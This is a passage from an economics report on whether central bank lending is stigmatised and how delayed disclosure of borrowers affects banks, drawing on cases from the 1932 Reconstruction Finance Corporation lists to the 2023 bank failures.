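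The collateral objection does not apply to the 2008 auctions, because the auctions and the window accepted the same collateral on the same terms. The older study is therefore the better evidence that stigma exists, even though its data predate the disclosure rule.

Scott also points out that the Home Loan Banks lend far more than the discount window, recently about $463 billion against $5.2 billion, and usually charge less. This helps explain why banks rarely need the window. It does not explain why a bank would pay more to avoid it, since a bank that borrows more cheaply elsewhere does not count as showing realised stigma.

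Scott's last objection is the strongest. Even if stigma makes banks pay a little more, no one has shown that it stops them from borrowing when they need the loan to survive. Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow, and other banks borrowed well over $100 billion from the window within days. Scott infers that banks may quickly overcome stigma in an emergency. Armantier and colleagues partly agree, writing that stigma did not fully prevent the Federal Reserve from acting as lender of last resort.

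They also report that 22 banks suffered runs in March 2023. In the 90 days before, nine of the 22 had borrowed federal funds at rates above the discount window's, and only one had borrowed from the window. This suggests that some banks turned to the window late, but we cannot tell whether an earlier loan would have prevented any of the runs.

### What bank officers say

The Federal Reserve also asks banks directly about their borrowing, and on 14 May 2026 it published two surveys of senior financial officers (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the *January 2026 Senior Financial Officer Survey Results* (Federal Reserve, 2026), officers rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the window if other funding became more expensive than its rate. Their ratings averaged 4.1 for trouble at their own bank and 4.2 for trouble across the market.

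Those answers are hard to reconcile with banks that regularly pay more than the window charges. But only 35 of the 100 institutions replied. Most of those surveyed were small, with a median size below $5 billion, so many would not appear in the federal funds data. The respondents were also telling the lender what they would do in a hypothetical crisis.

In an earlier survey, the Federal Reserve's *September 2025 Senior Financial Officer Survey Results* (2025), officers gave the gap between the window's rate and the rate on their preferred private source at which they would be indifferent between the two. The median was 25 basis points for those who preferred federal funds and 50 for those who preferred Home Loan Bank loans or Treasury repo. The question did not specify which rate would be higher, but the natural reading is that banks would pay that much more for private funding before turning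 to the window. Most of the average premiums in the table are smaller than these medians, as expected if the premiums are lower bounds.

The Federal Reserve's March *Senior Financial Officer Survey* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of delayed disclosure. It covered the Standing Repo Facility, whose borrowers the Federal Reserve also names after a delay. Officers from 52 banks that used the facility, or might want to, rated six influences other than price from minus 4 (strongly discouraging) to plus 4 (strongly encouraging).

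| Influence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Delayed publication of each borrower's transactions | −1.9 |
| No chance to offset the loans against repo lending on the balance sheet | −1.2 |
| Treatment by supervisors and regulators | −0.2 |
| Recent use of the operations, as published by the New York Fed | +0.2 |
| Limit on the size of each request | +0.4 |
| The Federal Reserve's public statements about the operations | +0.5 |

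Delayed publication was the strongest deterrent of the six, although the Federal Reserve describes it as only mildly discouraging. Banks generally prefer this repo facility to the discount window. Risk.net reported in *Repo facility preferred over discount window, SFOs say* that 34 of 38 officers would choose it when market rates were high. Eventual publication therefore seems to bother banks even when they use a facility they prefer.

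These ratings do not show how many banks stayed away or what they paid to stay away. They also may not apply to the discount window, since many banks in the survey cited by the Congressional Research Service said their supervisors' disapproval made them reluctant to borrow there.

### Whether the delay causes the stigma

Stigma predates the disclosure rule. In 2008 the Federal Reserve intended never to name ordinary borrowers, and banks still bid 44 basis points above the window's rate. Until 2003 the window lent below the Federal Reserve's target for the market rate, and a bank had to show that it had exhausted its private sources first, so anyone who learned of a loan could conclude that the bank had few other places to borrow. Armantier and colleagues note that bankers then learned to do whatever they could to avoid the window, and that the norm persists today, even among regulators.

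The timing of the premiums after 2014 also suggests other causes. The share of federal funds bought above the window's rate rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter, then fell back to almost nothing, while the two-year rule stayed the same. The rule cannot explain those swings, although it may have made banks more reluctant to use the window throughout.

Armantier and colleagues compare how much of their interest banks could have saved by using the window before and after the rule. The saving was 7.5 per cent compared with the auctions in 2007 and 2008, and 10.1 per cent compared with the more expensive federal funds between 2014 and 2024. These percentages depend heavily on the general level of interest rates. A premium of 6 basis points makes up almost a fifth of a bank's interest bill when the window charges 0.25 per cent, but less than 3 per cent when it charges 2.25 per cent.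 Very low rates in 2020 could therefore have raised the later figure even if stigma had not increased.

Banks paid a premium of at least 44 basis points to avoid the discount window in the 2008 auctions, and at least 43 in September 2019. These figures give no sign that the rule greatly increased stigma, but they are lower bounds from different markets.

A working paper by Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2024) covers discount window borrowing from 2003 to 2019, which includes years before and after the rule change. Comparing those years requires separating the rule's effect from the effects of everything else that changed after the crisis, including bankers' new fear of being called bailout recipients. For a cleaner test, the Federal Reserve would have to run two facilities at once, with the same price and collateral but different disclosure delays, and see how much extra banks would pay to borrow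 from one rather than the other. The discount window and the Bank Term Funding Program were both open in 2023 and had different disclosure dates, but the program also lent on better terms, so its popularity doesn't show what the delay was worth.

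## What happened when borrowers' names came out

In 1932 two public lenders in the United States offered banks similar loans, and in August one of them suddenly lost the ability to keep its borrowers' names secret. The two then differed mainly in disclosure, so comparing them comes close to a natural experiment on its effects. In other cases, names have come out within hours of a loan, after about a year, and after two or three years.

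### The lists of 1932

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, began lending to banks on 2 February 1932. Only 39 per cent of American banks could then borrow from the discount window, because the rest were not members of the Federal Reserve System. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, write that the Corporation guarded its borrowers' names closely and even used secret codes in its messages to banks. It charged 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than the discount window, but lent for longer and had more discretion over collateral.

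A law of 21 July 1932 required the Corporation to report its new borrowers to Congress every month. President Hoover dropped his plan to veto it after the Senate majority leader assured him that the public would not see the names unless Congress agreed. But on 22 August, while Congress was in recess, House clerk South Trimble gave the first report to the press. It covered loans approved between 21 and 31 July, so the names came out 22 to 32 days after approval. By 26 January 1933, Trimble had released four more lists, which added the loans approved in the rest of 1932 and loans above $100,000 going back to February.

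The first list is useful to economists because Trimble published every name he had. It included banks whose loans the Corporation approved on 21 July but not those approved a day earlier, so the two groups should have been about equally healthy. *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) compared banks on the lists with banks left off them and found that depositors withdrew more from the listed ones. *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) gives the estimate from a 2015 draft of Anbil's study, a 5 to 7 per cent fall in the ratio of deposits to assets. The loss was therefore painful for the average listed bank, but far smaller than the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

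The 2017 version of Anbil's paper, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, also reports that stigma faded for the first banks listed once later lists named others. That would make sense if depositors learned that borrowing was common. The finding carries less weight than the main result because the published article's abstract omits it.

### Publicity or weakness

Economists disagree about how much harm the lists did. Vossmeyer summarises two earlier studies with opposite results. James Butkiewicz (1995) followed the Corporation's total lending over time and concluded that publication offset its early success. Joseph Mason (2001) used records of individual banks and found that publication had positive effects.

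A study of totals over time can't separate the effect of the lists from that of anything else that changed in the same months, and the winter of 1932 to 1933 ended in a national banking panic. Mason avoided that problem but studied only members of the Federal Reserve System. Members were often healthier than other banks and could also borrow from the discount window, so they probably had less to fear from a list.

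Vossmeyer collected the original loan applications of member and nonmember banks in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. Of 1,794 banks, 908 applied, and the Corporation approved 800. Newspapers named 192 of the approved banks. She then estimated each bank's lending in January 1935, adjusting for its earlier finances and local economy. She also adjusted for how banks chose whether to apply and how the Corporation chose which to approve.

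An extra $10,000 from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation led to about $5,740 of lending by the bank in 1935, or $319 less if the *New York Times* had printed the bank's name. Publication also raised a listed bank's chance of failure by about half a percentage point. These effects are small, but Vossmeyer measured them more than two years after the first list, so the estimates could miss a sharp loss of deposits that a bank later recovered.

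Anbil and Vossmeyer found larger changes among member banks in the south-eastern states, where they had data on loans from both lenders. Compared with banks that used only the discount window, listed banks reduced their loans by 15.3 percentage points and their bond holdings by 9.8. Banks that kept borrowing from the Corporation after August 1932 reduced theirs by 5.5 and 5.2 points, although the newspapers had not named all of them. Some of the decline at listed banks therefore probably reflects the weakness of the Corporation's remaining customers. The difference of about ten points in lending is a better estimate of the effect of publicity, but still imperfect because the later lists picked out large loans.

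The bank reopenings of 1933 suggest that public news can move deposits even when it is a poor guide to a bank's health. In March of that year the government closed every bank in the country and then reopened them in stages. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade. Bad news about a bank may therefore still affect it after two years, although a late reopening, unlike an old loan, was an official judgment of the bank's condition.

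The lack of deposit insurance made all these reactions more severe. In an encyclopedia article on the Corporation, Butkiewicz points out that depositors then lost part or all of their money when a bank failed. Anyone who saw their bank's name in the newspaper had good reason to withdraw their money before finding out more.

### The banks that stopped applying

The lists seem to have done more harm by discouraging banks from applying to the Corporation than by hurting the banks they named. In the five states Vossmeyer studied, an average of 3.45 banks a day applied for the first time before 22 August 1932. From then until federal deposit insurance began at the start of 1934, the average was 0.60.

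First-time applications fell abruptly while many banks had still not applied. They would have fallen eventually even without the lists, since each bank can make only one. Banks still needed money. Repeat applications and renewals rose from about 1.3 a day to 3.4, although some of that rise reflects earlier loans coming up for renewal.

The timing of the fall suggests that newspaper publication mattered more than reporting to Congress. Vossmeyer's statistical model shows almost no change after 21 July, when banks learned that the Corporation would report their names to Congress, and a large one after 22 August, when the *New York Times* printed the first list. Publication raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by an estimated 23 percentage points. Confidential reports to legislators, like those American law now requires for emergency facilities, apparently deterred few banks, though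 they had only a month to do so before the list was printed.

To estimate the harm done by fear of publicity, Vossmeyer identified 218 banks that never applied for loans but closely resembled banks that received them. Borrowing would have lowered their average chance of failure by 1.6 percentage points, enough to prevent three or four of the group's 37 failures. Each $10,000 borrowed would have led to $6,640 of lending to customers. These figures assume that fear of publicity kept the banks away, but some may not have needed a loan.

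Publication also changed which banks borrowed from each lender. Before the first list came out, banks used the Corporation and the discount window interchangeably. Afterwards, 67 of the south-eastern banks stopped using the Corporation, and some of them went to the window instead. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019) reports that only weaker banks, with less cash and fewer easily sold assets, kept using the Corporation, while the discount window, which was confidential, attracted stronger banks.

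A bank's appearance on a later list was worse news than its appearance on the first. Banks named in August 1932 had borrowed expecting secrecy, but by December those named had borrowed knowing that the public would probably find out, which suggested that they were desperate. Publicity thus helped create the adverse selection that makes borrowers' names damaging. Listed banks, which had no secrecy left to lose, were 52 per cent more likely to borrow from the Corporation again.

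After deposit insurance began, new applications recovered to 1.23 a day. Vossmeyer takes this as a sign that insurance made banks more willing to accept the stigma. But the Corporation had also started buying shares in banks, which gave them capital they did not have to repay on a fixed date, and this may explain the recovery as much as insurance does.

### Northern Rock, September 2007

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in the north-east of England that raised only about a quarter of its money from ordinary savers. Most of the rest came from investors, who became unwilling to lend to it in August 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The authorities had agreed to provide it just that day and confirmed it the next morning. By then customers were queuing outside the branches.

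The queues ended after Monday 17 September, when the government announced that it would guarantee Northern Rock's deposits. The guarantee helps to separate the possible causes of the run, because it reduced depositors' exposure to loss while the loan was still public knowledge and the bank was no healthier than it had been on Friday.

Until then, British deposit insurance had paid the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000. A saver with £20,000 in the bank could lose £1,800 and might wait months for the rest, while a saver with £50,000 could lose £18,300. Queuing was sensible even for someone who thought the bank would probably survive. The BBC's report started the run, but it could hardly have done so if savers had had a full guarantee.

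Investors also left before depositors did. They had stopped renewing their loans to Northern Rock weeks before the report, which was why the bank needed to borrow from the Bank of England. Secrecy might have prevented the queues, but it would not have brought those investors back.

Northern Rock is a weaker example of the harm of leaks than it first appears, because the authorities were already about to announce the loan. Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, told members of Parliament that he would have preferred to lend in secret but that company disclosure law prevented it. The leak probably alarmed savers more, because they heard of a rescue before anyone had explained it, but an orderly announcement the next day might still have caused a run.

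The episode could also have discouraged other British banks from asking for help. Scott cites a 2012 review of the Bank of England's lending by Bill Winters, a former investment banker. It found that banks short of cash had hoarded it and pledged assets to private lenders for shorter periods, as one would expect of banks avoiding the central bank. Winters could not tell how much of this was due to reluctance to use the Bank's facilities.

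### HBOS and RBS, a year after the loans

In October 2008 the Bank of England lent in secret. Its loans to Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) peaked at £36.6 billion on 17 October, and its loans to HBOS, the owner of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, peaked at £25.4 billion on 13 November. Both banks had repaid their loans by mid-January 2009. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, revealed the loans to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 24 November 2009, about ten months after the last repayment.

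Depositors did not run. But by then the state owned 70 per cent of RBS and 43 per cent of Lloyds, which had taken over HBOS, so few people can have expected the government to let either bank fail. Share prices are a poor measure of the reaction because Lloyds was selling £13.5 billion of new shares at the time. We can't tell from this case whether a year's delay would have protected a bank without state support.

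Members of Parliament objected more to the secrecy about who bore the risk than to the loans themselves. The Treasury had promised to cover up to £18 billion of the Bank of England's possible losses without telling Parliament. Critics argued that it could at least have told the chairs of the relevant committees in confidence, roughly as American law now requires for emergency facilities.

Lloyds shareholders voted to take over HBOS on 19 November 2008, six days after HBOS's secret borrowing peaked. The shareholder document for the vote did not mention the loans. HBOS's own shareholders, who had not been told either, voted on 12 December, while their bank still owed the money. Lloyds shareholders later sued. In 2019 the High Court held that the document should have disclosed the emergency support, but it rejected their claim for compensation because the omission had not caused their loss.

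Investors may also act on information about emergency loans, but the usual argument for delay considers only creditors who might run. Lloyds shareholders were deciding whether to buy the borrower, and they learned of its loans only after the decision was irreversible. A two-year delay would have left them just as uninformed. Anyone who buys a bank's shares during the delay takes a similar risk, though usually a smaller one. Company law may also require a borrower to tell its shareholders what the central bank is keeping secret, as it did in the Northern Rock case. A rule that binds only the central bank does not resolve that conflict.

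### The releases of December 2010 and March 2011

The American releases that followed Dodd-Frank and the Bloomberg and Fox lawsuits were much larger. By then most of the loans were one to three years old. Most of the borrowing banks were still private companies with traded shares, so economists could look for a market reaction.

Blau, Hein and Whitby (2016) found that borrowers' share prices did not respond when the Federal Reserve published details of its emergency lending. The shares had fallen almost immediately after the borrowing began, with the largest falls at the institutions with the largest loans. Blau and his co-authors think investors were trading on information the Federal Reserve meant to keep private. But the shares may have fallen simply because a bank that needs a large loan is usually in trouble.

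Kleymenova (2013), in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, studied the discount window records that the Federal Reserve released on 31 March 2011. Her sample contains 197 listed banking groups that had used the window between March 2008 and March 2010. She matched them with similar groups that had not used it, and compared how the two sets of shares moved over the four days starting with the release.

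The borrowers' shares did better by 1.10 per cent. Trading in them fell to 26 per cent below normal, while price volatility did not change significantly. Kleymenova reads this combination as a sign that investors agreed about what the news meant, because people trade less when they agree. The part of the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices that reflects their fear of trading with someone better informed also narrowed over about a week, but it had widened again by the end of the next two quarters.

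The largest effect was on borrowing costs. When banks that had used the window issued bonds after the release, they paid 1.16 percentage points less than the matched banks, which saves $1.16 million a year on a $100 million bond. That difference seems too large to be entirely due to three-year-old news, especially as shares rose by only about 1 per cent. It also covers only banks that chose to issue bonds, and they may have done so because investors already thought well of them.

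Investors had reason to welcome the news that a bank had needed help. Only sound banks qualified for primary credit, so a loan was partly a sign that the bank was healthy. Borrowing had also been so common that being on the list revealed little about any one bank. Kleymenova cites research which found that more than half of large banks and a fifth of small ones used the window in those two years.

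Both studies also look mainly at survivors. A bank that had borrowed in 2008 and failed in 2009 had no share price in March 2011, and Kleymenova matched only banks that existed throughout the period she used. If the Federal Reserve had published the same names in October 2008, the list would have included banks that were about to fail, and investors would not have known which ones. The mild reaction in 2011 therefore does not show that publishing the names in 2008 would have been harmless.

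The release was also partly expected. Investors had known since 21 March, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, that the records would come out. They also knew from the December release that 59 of the 197 groups had borrowed from the Term Auction Facility. Some of the reaction could have come earlier, outside the four days measured.

### What the banks did next

Banks behaved as if they feared disclosure, even though investors had rewarded it. Kleymenova found that the borrowers later held more cash and other liquid assets, made less risky loans and investments, and borrowed less from other banks. The changes were stronger among banks that had used the window most. She concludes that they were preparing to avoid the window because they now knew the public would see their names after two years.

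If she is right, delayed disclosure has a hidden drawback, because a bank that keeps an extra $100 million in cash to avoid ever having to borrow from the Federal Reserve cannot lend that money to its customers. But regulators spent the years after the crisis trying to make banks hold more cash, and would have called the same change a success.

The evidence that disclosure led borrowers to hold more cash is weaker than the evidence on share prices. A bank that had to borrow from the discount window in 2008 had run short of cash, and that experience alone would lead prudent managers to hold more. Comparing it with a bank that had a similar balance sheet but never borrowed does not remove this difference. New liquidity rules were also coming, and would have required bigger changes from the banks that had relied most on emergency loans.

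Kleymenova's results fit the Federal Reserve's 2026 survey, in which bank officers said they disliked having loans published even after a delay. Shareholders may not mind learning about a two-year-old loan, even though the bank's officers would rather not see it published.

### The loans of 2023, published in 2025

The Federal Reserve's 2025 releases were routine. It disclosed every Bank Term Funding Program loan in March, and at about the same time it published the discount window loans of early 2023 in its regular quarterly files. Huther (2025), in *Takeaways from the data release of borrowing from the Fed*, counts 9,812 transactions in the program and 3,525 at the window in the first quarter of 2023.

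The individual loans show that three failed or failing banks and their successors accounted for most of the record borrowing in March 2023, although the weekly totals had seemed to suggest that hundreds of banks were in danger. Between 13 and 31 March, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, First Republic and their successors received more than 80 per cent of the money lent through the discount window, but only 3 per cent of the loans. *Learning from banks' 2023 borrowing from the Fed* (Huther and Gohel, 2025) attributes most of the spring borrowing to First Republic alone. Within three weeks of the first failures, all other banks' combined use of the window was back to its historical average.

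The new data also show that only three banks borrowed from the emergency program on the day it opened. The number of borrowers peaked on a Friday two weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, perhaps because managers wanted extra cash before the weekend. Credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers, used the program too. Huther found no noticeable shift of government bonds from the window to the program in March 2023. Some observers might have expected one, since the program valued those bonds more generously, and it would have left the window with riskier collateral.

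First Republic's loans are the best example so far of what naming borrowers after a delay can add to public accountability. The bank borrowed overnight until the end of March and then took a 90-day loan. On 21 April it repaid that loan early and took another, due in mid-May. Huther and Gohel think the likely reason was a new assessment of the bank's condition and collateral. After publishing poor results on 24 April, the bank added overnight loans, which grew until regulators closed it on 1 May, when it owed the Federal Reserve $79 billion.

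The Federal Reserve got all its money back. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, estimated its own loss at $13 billion and recovered it from other banks. Anyone can now ask whether the lending in late April gave First Republic a fair chance of survival or mainly gave uninsured depositors time to leave at the insurance fund's expense. The published data allow people to ask this more precisely than the weekly totals did, but they aren't enough to settle it because they don't include the Federal Reserve's assessment of the bank's solvency.

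The data are less informative about why the other banks borrowed. Huther and Gohel sorted the loans into tests and real needs by size, length and frequency, and treated round sums as likely tests. They classified most borrowers as testing. But these categories are rough, because the largest banks took round sums for 90 days in 2020 to encourage others to borrow, and supervisors may press healthy banks to borrow in a crisis. Huther and Gohel also wrote for the banks' trade association, which has an interest in showing that few banks were in serious trouble.

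No one seems to have published a study of how share prices reacted to the 2025 releases. Such a study would be limited because the three banks that had borrowed most of the money no longer had shareholders or depositors who could respond. First Republic had also told investors about its borrowing at the time.

### Comparing the delays

The table puts the shortest delay first.

| Event | Delay | What came out | Measured effect |
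|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Hours | The existence of emergency support | A run, which ended after a government guarantee |
| First list of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, August 1932 | 22 to 32 days | Borrowers' names | New applications fell from 3.45 to 0.60 a day (Vossmeyer) |
| All five lists, 1932 to 1933 | About three weeks to almost a year | Names and amounts | Deposits-to-assets ratio down 5 to 7 per cent at listed banks (2015 draft of Anbil) |
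| HBOS and RBS, 2009 | 10 to 14 months | Two names and the peak amounts | No run, and no reliable measure from share prices |
| Federal Reserve's crisis loans, 2010 and 2011 | Mostly one to three years | Names, amounts and dates | No share price reaction (Blau and colleagues), or a rise of 1.10 per cent after the March 2011 release (Kleymenova) |
| Loans of 2023, published in 2025 | One to two years for the program, about two for the window | Every loan | No published estimate of a market reaction |

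The harm appears to shrink as the delay grows, but the table can't isolate the effect of delay because other conditions changed too. The short delays all ended during a crisis, and the long ones ended after it. A name published two years into a continuing depression might do as much damage as one published after a month. Depositors in 1932 had no federal insurance, those at Northern Rock had partial insurance, and the state was a major shareholder in RBS and HBOS. The weakest borrowers had often disappeared before the later releases. The outcomes also can't be compared on one scale, since some are falls in deposits and others are rises in share prices.

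Economists could get a better estimate by comparing loans of different ages within one release. In December 2010 the Federal Reserve named, on a single day, banks that had borrowed nine months earlier and others that had borrowed three years earlier. If the age of a loan matters, the recent borrowers' shares should have done worse, after adjusting for loan size and the banks' health that day. Trimble's later lists offer a similar comparison in the middle of a crisis, because they named both loans a few weeks old and loans from February. This comparison would be less clean, since the lists included only the larger of the old loans, but it would come closest to showing how fast the effect of such news fades while depositors are still frightened.

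## Whether borrowers stay hidden during the delay

A legal delay protects a borrower only until somebody works out its name. The Federal Reserve publishes lending figures every Thursday, and banks publish accounts every quarter. If investors can identify a borrower from either, the real delay may be days or weeks instead of the legal two years.

### Finding one bank in the weekly report

Each bank borrows from the Reserve Bank of the district where it has its headquarters. The weekly balance sheet report includes a balance sheet for every Reserve Bank, and until March 2020 each one showed loans on a separate line. A sudden jump in one district's loans was therefore a clue to who had borrowed.

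The Fed's weekly figures on lending by district are most revealing when investors already doubt a big bank. In *Weekly Fed Report Still Drives Discount Window Stigma* (2024), Steven Kelly, a researcher at the Yale Program on Financial Stability, argues that the report still reveals any large bank's borrowing. He gave an example in a Macro Musings podcast interview, *Steven Kelly on the Financial Stability Implications of the Discount Window*. Suppose investors are worried about PNC, which belongs to the Cleveland district, and lending there rises by $10 billion. Hardly any other bank in the district could have borrowed that much, so investors conclude that PNC used the discount window. Kelly said the same increase in the Dallas district in the spring of 2023 would have led investors to suspect Charles Schwab, a brokerage firm with a large bank. He quotes PNC's chief executive, William Demchak,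 as saying that "the second we borrow, it will show up in that data."

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve tried to hide jumps in individual Reserve Banks' lending. It combined each Reserve Bank's loans and bond holdings into a single figure, and now publishes discount window lending separately only for the country as a whole. Truth in Accounting, a group that monitors public finances, quotes the Federal Reserve as saying the change would help encourage banks to use the window during the pandemic.

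Kelly thinks an analyst can undo the merger with a few spreadsheet cells. The Federal Reserve divides its bond portfolio among the twelve Reserve Banks and discloses enough for outsiders to estimate each one's share. Suppose, using invented figures, that Cleveland holds 5 per cent of the bonds and the national portfolio shrinks by $20 billion in a week. Cleveland's combined line should then fall by $1 billion. If it rises by $9 billion, lending there must have grown by about $10 billion.

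The estimate is rough, but it can still reveal a large loan. If Cleveland's true share were 5.1 per cent, the analyst would be wrong by $20 million. An error of that size would hide a $3 million loan, about the median for the discount window, but not a $10 billion one.

Journalists did something similar in March 2023, when the Wall Street Journal charted the increase in each district in the week Silicon Valley Bank failed. The calculation was easier because the Federal Reserve was no longer buying bonds. San Francisco and New York stood out. Kelly recalls that people took this fairly calmly because everyone already knew which banks in those districts were in trouble. He argues well that such figures could also expose a bank that might otherwise survive, but his examples, PNC and Schwab, are hypothetical.

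Even the national totals can reveal a borrower that is large enough. Kitco's *Fed data shows failed bank First Republic was key central bank borrower* (2023) reported that discount window lending fell from $73.9 billion to $5.3 billion in the week ending the Wednesday after First Republic failed, so the bank must have owed most of the $68.6 billion difference. The Federal Reserve did not have to publish the loan itself for another two years. The discovery could not hurt First Republic, which had already closed, and it may have helped other banks. Kelly said at the time that so much borrowing by one bank was evidence against a broader crisis.

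Kelly would like the Federal Reserve to combine more of the figures. The law requires a weekly balance sheet for each Reserve Bank, but the 2020 change suggests that the Federal Reserve has some freedom over how detailed it is.

### Share prices after a loan, 2003 to 2019

If investors were finding out about loans, the borrowers' share prices should react. Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2023), both economists at the Richmond Fed, tested this in *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending* using the Federal Reserve's confidential records. They left out test loans of $10,000 or less and counted 42,726 primary credit loans to 2,958 borrowers between 2003 and 2019. On average, 513 institutions borrowed each year. The median loan was for $3.13 million and lasted one day.

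They compared each listed bank's share price after a loan with the price predicted from movements in the whole market, and found no general fall. During the financial crisis, the borrowers' shares gained about 1 per cent over three days, perhaps because investors could see that the banks were paying their debts but not where the money came from. Blau, Hein and Whitby, who studied the emergency lending, found instead that shares fell soon after banks began borrowing in the crisis. The results may differ because they concern different loans.

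Beyhaghi and Gerlach also tested for the kind of exposure that worries Kelly. They looked at bank shares around the weekly release in districts where lending had risen abnormally. They found no unusual movement for the average bank in such a district, for its largest banks, or for the biggest banks in districts with only a few exceptionally large ones. The result is more impressive because the report still gave each district's loans on a separate line throughout those years, which made borrowers easier to find than they are now.

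Investors who knew about the loans would have had reason to care, because borrowers defaulted about three times as often as non-borrowers, even after Beyhaghi and Gerlach adjusted for what the public could observe about each bank. This makes it less likely that prices stayed still because investors knew and didn't care. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar found fewer failures among discount window borrowers than among banks in general between 2014 and 2024, but they compared simple failure rates, and the period leaves out the financial crisis. Beyhaghi and Gerlach conclude that the Federal Reserve hides its borrowers effectively.

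Banks may also worry that their supervisors will hold loans against them. The two economists tested this by comparing federal and state examiners. The Federal Reserve and state supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, usually a year at a time. Only the Federal Reserve has full access to the discount window's records. If its examiners held loans against banks, they should have downgraded borrowers more often than state supervisors did, but they did not. Fewer than 1 per cent of the Richmond Fed's examination reports on banks that had borrowed mentioned a loan, and none treated it as a bad sign.

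All these tests measure average reactions, which a rare disaster would hardly change. If investors discovered one borrower in a thousand and its shares fell by 10 per cent, the average fall across all borrowers would be 0.01 per cent, which no study of share prices could detect. Yet in the earlier example of a $1 billion overnight loan, a one in 800 chance of exposure was enough to deter the bank from borrowing. So even if share prices show that discovery was uncommon, banks may still have had good reason to fear it.

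The banks with most to fear from exposure may also have avoided borrowing, as Beyhaghi and Gerlach acknowledge, so nobody can observe what would have happened to them if they had borrowed. The records also end before the 2023 crisis, which mostly affected mid-sized banks. Kelly told Sablik that mid-sized and larger banks are most at risk of exposure.

Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that secrecy may prolong the stigma of borrowing, because a bank cannot see that hundreds of others borrow every year without harm. This explanation was more convincing before the first borrowers' names came out in September 2012. A nervous bank can now look up what happened to earlier borrowers' shares, though not their supervisory ratings, which remain confidential.

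### First loans in March 2023

A newer study, *Does the Stock Market Stigmatize Banks that Borrow from the Fed?* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar, 2026), published by the New York Fed on 17 November, gives more reason to think that investors may notice the borrowing. It examined banks that took their first loans of the crisis between 8 and 31 March 2023. It compared them with 207 banks that used neither the discount window nor the Bank Term Funding Program, over the seven trading days before and after each first loan, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed study finds bank borrowing stigma differs by facility* (2026).

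The researchers looked at more than whether a borrower's shares fell. They built portfolios reflecting four possible weaknesses in a bank: uninsured deposits, cash holdings, capital and unrealised losses on securities. If a bank's shares start to move with the uninsured deposits portfolio, investors have presumably begun to judge that bank by its uninsured deposits. Investors gave little attention to any of these weaknesses before the run and much more once it began.

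| | Discount window | Bank Term Funding Program |
|---|---|---|
| Banks taking a first loan | 33 | 34 |
| Length of loan | Short | Up to a year |
| Valuation of securities pledged | Market price | Face value |
| Interest rate | Primary credit rate | Typically lower |
| Sensitivity to uninsured deposits after the loan | Higher on days four to seven | No detectable change |
| Sensitivity to capital after the loan | Higher on days four to seven and over the whole week | No detectable change |

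The results in the last two rows cover banks that used only one of the two facilities.

The timing would fit investors discovering a loan through the weekly report, since at least one report appears within five trading days of any loan. But a bank's worsening troubles might also have led it to borrow and investors to worry, without anyone learning of the loan. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues could not fully separate these possibilities. They had also found, in the earlier *Reading the Panic* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar, 2025), that investors in March 2023 seemed to follow media coverage more than banks' finances. A bank in the headlines would therefore have been more likely both to lose deposits and to attract nervous investors.

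If investors did learn of the loans, the terms could explain why only one facility alarmed them. A bank with government bonds that had a face value of $100 million but a market value of $85 million could borrow $100 million from the program, or no more than $85 million from the window. Investors could reasonably see a loan from the window as a sign of weakness, because the bank might have run out of suitable bonds and had only customer loans left to pledge. They could infer much less from a program loan, because even a healthy bank might want one.

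The discount window also carried its old stigma, while the program was new and dealt with a problem that many banks shared. The legal delay does not explain the difference, because it was about two years at both facilities for loans made in March 2023.

The program may have reassured investors enough to offset any bad news in the borrowing. In *Calming the Panic*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar (2025) found that the program's announcement and the loans that followed substantially reduced the risk investors saw in banks, while discount window loans did not. So investors might have known about both kinds of loan but worried only about those from the discount window.

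The result could also be due to chance. Ten banks used both facilities, which seems to leave only 23 that used the window alone and 24 that used the program alone. Detecting a change in one small group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ, and EconoTimes reports that the comparison between them was not statistically decisive. The program's first borrowers also came later, because the Federal Reserve did not announce it until 12 March, after the two most frightening days of the run.

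### Borrowers that identify themselves

First Republic was open with investors about borrowing from the Federal Reserve, according to Huther and Gohel. The bank lost $25 billion in deposits on 10 March 2023 and announced two days later that it had access to $70 billion in unused liquidity, according to *United States*, a case study of its emergency funding by Gupta, French and Kelly (2025). The announcement let the bank show depositors that it had the cash to pay them, but it also drew attention to how much the bank might need.

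The bank failed seven weeks later, but its openness can't have started the run, which was already under way. Secrecy probably wouldn't have saved it. Kelly points out in the Macro Musings interview that the government-run successor to Silicon Valley Bank kept losing deposits even though it advertised unlimited insurance on them. Customers also want a bank that will be there to lend to them next year, and neither a guarantee nor a hidden loan can ensure that.

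A bank may have to reveal a loan in its accounts even if it would rather keep it secret. Beyhaghi and Gerlach note that the law doesn't require banks to announce their discount window loans, and that an overnight loan usually doesn't appear in a quarterly balance sheet. But a loan still outstanding on the last day of the quarter does. The 90-day loan that First Republic took on the last day of March 2023 therefore belonged in its first-quarter accounts, and the bank published its results less than four weeks later. Such accounts may show only a total for borrowed money, without the lender's name. Even so, a bank that borrows from the central bank for several months can hardly count on two years of secrecy.

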